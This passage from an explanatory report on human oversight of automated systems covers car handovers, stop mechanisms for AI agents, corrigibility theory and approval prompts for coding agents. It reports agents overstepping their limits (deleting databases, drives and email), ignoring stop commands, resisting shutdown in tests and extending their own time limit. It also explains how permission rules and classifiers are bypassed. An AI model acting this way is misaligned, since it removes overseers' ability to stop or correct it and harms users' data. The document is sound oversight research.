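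Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The factory braking avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the speed at impact to below 16 km/h. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

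The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. That would probably have been enough, with little time to spare. To stop before reaching her, the operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the preceding curve, and drivers in the Level 2 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled took 2.14 seconds on average. Slowing down or steering might still have saved her.

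The operator of the Uber test car that crashed had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, and its managers rarely looked at the video from the camera facing the driver's seat. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the cars and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

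The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. A person in a complex automated system can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the system fails, as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. The operator was plainly wrong to stream a television programme at the wheel, but Uber had left a bored person as the main safeguard and could have seen that she wasn't watching the road.

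### Sharing the wheel

One way to keep drivers involved is to have them share control with the machine the whole time. In the simplest form of shared control, the designer sets a fixed weight, w, for the driver's input, and the machine's input gets the remaining weight. If w is 0.25 and the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees while the machine steers straight ahead, the car responds as if the wheel had been turned 5 degrees.

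In other designs, the machine's share of control changes with the situation. It may be larger near the edge of the lane, when the machine has a high-confidence estimate of what the driver is trying to do, or when sensors suggest that the driver is drowsy.

The driver can also set the weight physically. Suppose a motor and a pair of hands both pull on the same steering wheel, each like a spring that draws it towards a preferred angle. The wheel settles where the forces balance, which gives

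w = k(person) / [k(person) + k(machine)]

where k is the stiffness of each spring. A driver who holds the wheel three times as stiffly as the motor has a weight of 0.75. If she relaxes her arms, her weight falls towards zero even though her hands are still on the wheel. This is one reason to doubt that contact with the wheel says much about who is in control.

Averaging can also cause a crash. Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle while the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either turn would avoid it, but with w at 0.5 the car goes straight into it. A shared system therefore has to detect disagreement and let one side decide. The driver must also be able to feel which side has control, because if w suddenly rose, the same hand movement would turn the car much more sharply.

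Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a car with less precise lane-keeping might hold its driver's attention better, because the driver would steer more often and trust the car less. This is a conjecture, and acting on it would mean making the car worse at lane-keeping to keep the driver attentive.

### Driving from a distance

A remote driver works through cameras and a data link, and the link adds delay to the driver's reaction time. The Verge quotes the robotaxi company Waymo as saying the delay between its cars and its remote staff is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. If that figure covers only the signal from the car to the operator, the operator's command takes additional time to reach the car.

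Delay matters most for continuous steering. The operator sees where the car was, corrects an error that has since changed, and can easily overshoot. In a simple model, the operator moves the car sideways at a speed proportional to how far off its line it appears to be. With a total delay of τ seconds, the car returns to its line without overshooting only if that speed is at most 1/(eτ) metres per second for each metre of offset, where e is about 2.72. A driver in the car, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, could correct a one-metre offset at an initial sideways speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. If the remote link adds another 0.25 seconds, the limit halves to about 0.7 metres per second, so the remote driver has to steer more gently or drive more slowly.

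A varying delay is even harder to handle, because the operator can't learn to allow for it. Sometimes the link fails completely. A common safeguard is to send the car a signal many times a second and have it stop automatically when several fail to arrive. At 50 km/h, waiting 0.2 seconds before braking means the car travels under three metres without a driver, but short interruptions will make it stop often, while waiting two seconds means it travels 28 metres. Either way, the car needs enough autonomy to stop safely without help, which removes much of the appeal of remote driving as a substitute for autonomy.

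Robotaxi companies mostly avoid the problem by having staff advise the car. A remote assistant might suggest a way round a blocked lane when the car asks for help, while the car's own software continues to steer and brake. A suggestion that arrives a quarter of a second late does no harm if the car is waiting for it. In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo said that its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car. Delay matters less there because a car moving at 5 km/h travels only 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. Advice also takes less of each worker's time, and Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports only about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles.

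These are the company's own statements, and US politicians have begun to question them. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that his concerns include privacy and national security as well as safety, since some of the staff work overseas. Markey's office (2026) found that delays varied between companies, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is safe. Markey planned to introduce a bill with standards for delay, among other things.

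The main safety argument for advice is that the car can reject a bad suggestion. Every company in the inquiry claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office pointed to an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. If a car follows whatever its adviser says, the adviser is in effect driving it, with less information than a driver would have. A company can test whether its cars reject bad advice by deliberately sending some to a car on a closed track.

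### When to stop instead

In the motorway example, the slower driver hit a stationary vehicle that the car had detected 250 metres away. If the car had braked by itself at a gentle 3 m/s², it would have stopped in 185 metres. An automatic stop is better than a handover when the car has room to stop, standing still is safe, and a slow driver might not respond in time. It is also better when nobody can be sure that the driver is awake or that a remote driver still has a connection.

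Stopping isn't always safe, though. A car that stops in a fast lane or a tunnel can cause a collision behind it, and the driver might have been able to steer around the obstacle. The NTSB's report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not attribute these to unnecessary braking, but they show how exposed a car is to the traffic behind it. False alarms add to the risk, as Uber feared when it suppressed braking in Tempe.

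An automatic stop also depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong. In the Volvo experiment, the car behaved as though the lane were clear, so nothing triggered a stop or a request for help. A separate emergency braking system, with its own sensors and software, may catch some errors that the main system misses.

The car can also combine the two responses by starting to brake as soon as it issues the takeover request. If it slows at a mild 2 m/s² in the motorway example, the driver who takes 5.4 seconds to respond still has 98 metres left when she makes her first input and needs only 36 to stop. If the object turns out to be an empty bag, she can press the accelerator and drive on.

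## Stopping the system

A supervisor can stop a system without the practised skill or full understanding of the situation that she would need to take it over. She only has to suspect a problem strongly enough to press a button. But the command has to reach everything that is still acting, and the system has to be safe once it halts.

### Stop categories for machines

Some machines remain dangerous after the power goes off, so IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

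| Category | What happens | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | A small conveyor that comes to rest by itself | Heavy parts coast, and a raised load falls unless a brake holds it |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a halt, then cut the power | A fast robot arm that needs power to brake | The controls must keep working until it halts |
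| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a halt and leave the power on | A robot that pauses while a worker loads a part | A fault could set it moving again |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because category 2 leaves the machine able to move. The safer choice depends on the machine. Suppose a heavy grinding wheel coasts for 60 seconds after a power cut, but its motor can brake it in 4 seconds. Cutting the power at once would leave the wheel dangerous for 56 seconds longer. Since the motor might fail to brake, the machine also needs a timer that cuts the power if braking takes too long.

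A command named "stop" may not stop every kind of movement. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* documents one in a software library that drives motors. The library sends it ahead of all other messages, because an ordinary request would have to wait for the movement it was meant to interrupt. The command halts only continuous motion and a few maintenance routines. A motor moving to a set position completes the move, so an operator who had tested the command only on continuous motion would wrongly conclude that it always works.

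### What a stop must reach in software

An AI agent has no single motor to switch off. Its work may be going on in several places:

- **Running processes.** The agent may have started a separate program, such as a script that empties folders, which carries on after the agent halts.
- **Sub-agents.** An agent can start further agents to share the work, and each of those can start programs of its own.
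- **Queued and scheduled actions.** A mail server may already have accepted a batch of deletions, and a calendar may hold a job for tonight.
- **Credentials.** Passwords and access tokens (digital keys to an account) let any surviving process go on acting.

Revoking credentials early helps because it also cuts off access for processes that the supervisor doesn't know about, but she has to know which credentials the agent holds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups in roughly nine seconds. It used a token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to destroy live data. Revoking only the database password would have left that token working. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, perhaps an hour later, so the supervisor should check in advance whether revocation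 takes effect immediately.

The machine stop categories have rough equivalents for AI agents. Killing every process at once is like category 0, and it can leave a job half done, for example with files moved and no record of where they went. Letting the agent finish its current step before revoking its access is like category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its access intact is like category 2, which gives the supervisor time to ask a question but is a poor response to an emergency.

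No kind of stop undoes what an agent has already done. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put that person back. An action can be undone only if it leaves intact what is needed to reverse it, so the designer has to arrange for this beforehand, for instance by letting the agent move files to the trash but not empty it.

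### Actions that run before the stop works

The number of actions between the first error and an effective stop is

N = r × t + q

where r is the number of actions per second, t is the time in seconds from the first error until the stop reaches the agent, and q is the number of queued actions that run anyway. In the earlier example of the mail agent, r was 2, the user took 390 seconds to notice, understand, decide and send the command, and 60 deletions were in the queue. The agent therefore deleted 840 messages after its first mistake, though some of them may really have been advertising.

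With an empty queue, the totals look like this:

| Action rate | Stop after 5 s | Stop after 1 min | Stop after 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action every 10 s | 0 or 1 | 6 | 60 |
| 2 actions per second | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Ten agents, each at 2 per second | 100 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

A designer can also use the formula in reverse to set a speed limit. If the user can tolerate 20 wrong deletions and needs two minutes to stop the agent, the agent should delete at most one message every six seconds. Clearing 4,000 messages at that pace would take almost seven hours, so it makes sense to limit only permanent deletion and let the agent archive at any speed.

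Another method is to give the agent credentials that expire every five minutes unless the supervisor, or a program that checks on the agent, renews them. If she falls asleep while the agent is making two deletions per second, it can make at most 600 more before it loses access.

However, counting actions can understate the harm, because one command may affect thousands of items. A rate limit would not have protected the company that lost its database to a single deletion. An action like that needs to be blocked or approved before it runs.

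### The mailbox that went on emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes messages through chat apps. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can consider at once. The software then replaced earlier text with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*, and her instruction disappeared.

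At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out everything old. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted". "Irreversibly" may be too strong, because the commands in Yue's screenshots referred to trashing mail, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

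OpenClaw had a working stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue the program had a built-in command, a plain "stop". PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* notes that she tried several variations but never sent the word on its own. Her messages therefore probably went to the language model as more conversation, while the program that ran the model kept running.

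The next release, OpenClaw (2026), added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match her wording. All three of her commands now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, that's my personal inbox" would not halt the agent. By default, a message like that only guides the model the next time it takes in new input. To end a program running in the background, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, which is unlikely to work if the agent is ignoring her.

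A longer list of stop phrases helps, but a frightened person shouldn't have to remember any of them. A button that ends the processes directly would work whatever Yue typed. Her original instruction had the same weakness as her stop messages. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could still have suggested deletions after forgetting her instruction, but it could not have deleted anything.

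The only source for the story is one person's posts, and PC Gamer questioned whether it happened. The lesson for designers applies even if it didn't, because according to OpenClaw's own documentation, some messages halt a run and others don't.

### Failed stops among 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases, dating from 2016 to 2026, into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type. They classed 42 incidents as "intervention or handoff failure". In each, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system, override it or pass the matter to a human, but the attempt did not restore human control.

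All 42 incidents were included because an attempt to stop the system failed, so they can't show how often stop commands fail. Seventeen involved high autonomy, where the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The other 25 involved low autonomy, where a person took part at every step. For example, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them.

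A separate type covers incidents in which the problem was visible but people had no real opportunity to act before it took effect. Of these 60 incidents, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. In the published record of such agents, people ran out of time about three times as often as they tried and failed to regain control.

These figures don't measure how often stopping fails in ordinary use, because users interrupt agents in everyday work and successful stops rarely make the news. The collection is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed more than 200 in all.

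In these incidents, people generally regained control eventually from outside the conversation with the system, through another device or an administrator. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out, and he could not stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. Designers can spare people this trouble by building in a stop control that is separate from the conversation.

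### The off-switch game

Nothing suggests that Yue's agent was trying to avoid being stopped. But an agent that plans ahead could have a reason to resist, since it can't finish a task once it is off. In tests, language models have usually complied with shutdown, but some have interfered with it, occasionally even when explicitly told to allow it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

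Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A perfect supervisor would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

Real supervisors make mistakes. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, as before, deferring is worth

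7 × (1 − F) − 6 × (1 − H)

| Supervisor | H | F | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 7.0 |
| Passes 86.4% of bad actions, blocks no good ones | 13.6% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Passes 86.4% of bad actions, blocks 12% of good ones | 13.6% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The 86.4% figure comes from research on approval prompts, the next channel discussed. With a supervisor this lenient, deferring is still slightly better than acting without asking, but only if she rarely blocks good actions. If she blocks more than about 12% of them, the robot serves her better by not asking. In this model, an inattentive supervisor catches fewer errors and also gives the robot less reason to defer to her.

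The robot's confidence has a similar effect. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and a perfect supervisor adds only 0.2. Even if she caught every bad action, blocking just over 2% of the good ones would cancel that benefit. Little deference makes sense when the robot's confidence is justified, but an agent that is confident and wrong is the one people most need to switch off, and in this game it has almost no reason to let them. Ryan Carey pursued this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which shows that an agent may stop deferring if its designers made a mistake in specifying its goals or beliefs.

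The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. This assumption is reasonable for studying incentives, but nobody can simply write that goal into a language model, and a model that acquired a different goal in training would not have the same reason to defer.

### Safe interruptibility

Even a simple learning system can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The robot therefore gets less reward for going outside and may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

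Suppose sorting is worth 6 points, fetching is worth 10, and it rains half the time. A method that learns from the actions that actually follow, such as Sarsa, averages the 10 points from dry days with the 0 from wet ones. It values going outside at 5, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning values each step by the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it, so it values going outside at 10 and the robot goes out.

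Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa has it after a small change. One condition is that the interruptions leave the agent enough room to explore, because an agent that is stopped every time it tries a task can't learn how much reward the task brings.

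The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from being interrupted. The robot will keep going out in the rain, and if rain damages it, the designer has to teach it that separately. The result also concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, so it offers little reassurance about a language-model agent that finds an email saying someone plans to switch it off that afternoon.

### Corrigibility

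Corrigibility is the broader aim of building an agent that cooperates when people try to correct it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out what this requires in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or shut it down, and it shouldn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge. It should repair its safety controls, or at least report that they are broken. Any agents it creates should accept correction too.

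One proposal is to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. The agent would then give up almost 10 to disable the button. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 for shutting down, the agent gains nothing by disabling it. The bonus has to be exact. With a bonus of 9, the agent still has a small incentive to resist, and with 11, it has an incentive to get itself shut down and might frighten its operator into pressing the button.

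An agent has no reason to keep its shutdown button working if a bonus exactly offsets what it loses by being shut down. If a wire in the button comes loose and fixing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent will leave it loose. For the same reason, it won't make its sub-agents obey the button. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

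Some critics object to the aim itself. An agent that accepts every correction will accept one from a thief with the administrator's password, so it matters who is allowed to give the order. It will also obey a mistaken supervisor, and the off-switch game shows that this can do more harm than good. The usual reply is that nobody can yet check an agent's judgement well enough to let it overrule people. The user could lose her court notice if the mail agent resists a stop, which is worse than having some newsletters unsorted for a day after an unnecessary stop. This argument is weaker when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in a tunnel.

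A supervisor can act before these questions are settled. Sakana AI's research program could try to extend its own time limit because the limit was in code it could edit. A limit enforced from a separate machine that the program couldn't access would have held whether or not the program was corrigible.

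## Approving actions before they run

An approval prompt similarly blocks a single action until the supervisor decides whether to allow it. She can take as long as she likes, but she has to read and understand each request, possibly hundreds of times a day.

### How a coding agent asks

Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent. The user describes a change to a program, and the agent edits files and runs commands to make it. The language model only proposes each action. The software around it, called the *harness*, decides whether the action runs. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of rule, which the harness checks in this order:

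1. A *deny* rule blocks the action.
2. An *ask* rule makes the harness ask the user.
3. An *allow* rule lets the action run without a question.

The first rule that matches an action applies. If a company denies every command for its cloud service, a rule allowing one harmless command for that service has no effect. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen. In Manual mode, the harness runs simple file-reading commands without asking, but asks the user before most other actions.

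When the agent is about to test a program, for example, the prompt shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can answer yes, yes without being asked again about such commands, or no. She can add a comment to a plain yes or a no. If she answers no without a comment, the agent stops working, but if she gives a reason, it reads the reason and continues.

An agent that keeps working after a user refuses a request may look for another way to do the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who objects to the purpose of a command, not just the command itself, should say so in the comment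 sent with the refusal.

Rules also have gaps because they match the text of a command. A deny rule for `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach.

People have a similar problem when a prompt shows them only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

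### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

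Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its *classifier*, a second language model that judges actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published totals give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Two weak checks can work well together if they miss different things, but the testers also missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers had been as likely to catch those commands as any others, they would have caught about 16 instead of six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

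Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, though testers may also have grown tired or learned that nothing in the test environment mattered. Those who got through 50 prompts may simply have clicked fastest.

The 13.6% has a margin of sampling error of only about two percentage points either way, but it is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary users. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they may have approved destructive commands that they would have blocked to protect their own files. However, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before it began making the classifier the default for many customers.

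The article gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so the closest figures come from other data. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so if most requests are harmless, their false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 3%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees.

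That earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In many of the misses, the classifier misjudged consent. For example, it would correctly identify that an action overwrote shared code, but treat "clean up the PR" (PR means a proposed code change) as permission to do so.

The planted command is better evidence of whether users read requests than the 97% approval rate, because every tester should have refused it. Anthropic treats the approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine.

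Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. A language model also graded the sessions.

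### How practitioners decide

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Some of those who say they read carefully probably overestimate themselves, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command.

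Practitioners try to save their attention for requests that look risky. About three-quarters check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. They relax when the agent only reads files or works in a sandbox. More than half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or full administrator rights. One interviewee, who once received a request to delete the entire C drive, generally asks the agent to explain a deletion before deciding whether to allow it.

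This approach saves time, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance, and it fails when there are too many requests or too little time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code can still be careless about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the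 code would not reveal that a command had copied a password to another server.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes developers careless, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make them more careful.

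Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review. Claude Code's users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some of these commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

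### Rules written in advance

If people judge poorly when requests come one after another, it seems sensible to let them decide once, calmly, before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

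One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
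|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s, including setting the rules |

The standing rules blocked least because most of them sent the decision back to a prompt, where participants usually said yes. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

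People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while people asked about every action approved 40%. Part of that gap may exist because strict participants who chose "never" for private information did not see those prompts, which left more lenient participants to answer them. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even when everyone who chose "never" is counted, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%) let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people asked about every action (35%).

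If the group with standing rules had refused prompts at the same rate as the group asked to approve every action, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, matching that group with fewer prompts. People may have approved more because setting rules made them feel safe, but the study can't show whether that was the reason.

Some participants also approved actions that they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take. Their "ask" rules later prompted them about 56 of these actions, and they approved 24. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions. In this simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked no necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

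The study lasted about 11 minutes and had no real stakes. Some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed and may have welcomed. After correction for multiple comparisons, the standing rules remained reliably worse than approving each action, but not reliably worse than automated review.

Yan's results also give a human false-alarm rate. People who had to approve each action before it ran allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and wrongly refused the other 5.9%. The table lists this rate beside the closest figures for Claude Code.

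| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | about 3%, from ordinary users | 0.8 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 83% to 89% | 0.4%, from employees' sessions | 3.6 to 3.9 |

Only the middle row's two figures come from the same people doing the same task, so the other rows are rough estimates. Yan's participants may have done better than the testers because their prompts described consequences in plain language. The participants also saw only 18 requests, seven of which were overreach, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

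Narrower rules might be easier to commit to than Yan's four broad categories. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system whose prompts let the user choose a scope, such as searching one folder. ConLeash then runs later searches in that folder without asking, but prompts the user again before a search elsewhere. On the researchers' own benchmark, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond the permitted scope. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in a conventional system. These results show that the software can enforce a scope, but they are much weaker evidence that people choose a safe one.

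### Asking only about irreversible actions

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, but only four of those requests concern actions that nobody can undo. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each decision when they approved everything. At that pace, 200 requests take about 26 minutes. A user who sees only the four irreversible actions can spend a full minute on each and still finish 22 minutes sooner. She also never reaches the fiftieth prompt of a session, by which point Anthropic's testers rarely refused.

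In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

The main difficulty is deciding which actions are irreversible. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by the kind of action they perform, then simulated a ban on each kind. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The model worked from descriptions of the tools, so it couldn't tell a harmless use from a harmful one or whether there was a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and how.

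For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This saves clicks, but the action goes ahead if the user is looking away.

### Approving a plan

Approving a plan lets the user make one larger decision instead of many small ones. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes down what it intends to do. Unless the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks, the agent can't edit the code until she approves the plan. She can edit the plan herself or send it back with comments.

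Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people engage with plans much more than with single commands. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans, because sending a plan back is also the normal way to refine it. A better test would be to plant a serious mistake in some plans and count how many people notice.

A plan can also reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work, and misunderstandings are the kind of problem that developers most often step in to correct. Wu and colleagues' respondents said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

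But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out safely. If the mail agent's plan includes "delete all messages from automated senders", the user may remember that the court uses an automated sender. If the plan lists only "delete advertising", she has no reason to object, even if the agent would delete the same messages. The agent may also depart from the plan later. In Claude Code, one way of approving a plan leaves approval of later actions to the classifier, so the user may never see the step that goes wrong.

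Plan approval therefore works best with a second check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, another coding agent, asks users to approve its plan and later its finished code. An agent could also ask again whenever it departs from the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted agents to do this, compared with 34% of the others.

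### Requiring a reason

When an approval prompt requires only a click, the user can approve an action without thinking about it. The designer can require her to write a reason first. To explain why the agent should delete a database, she has to look at which database it is.

Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested requiring people to write a reason at each prompt. If a reason takes 15 seconds to write, 200 prompts take 50 minutes, and most people will start typing "ok" long before the end. Four prompts a day take one minute. A specific question is harder to answer without looking than a request for any reason. For example, the prompt could ask the user to type the name of the database or the number of files that will be deleted.

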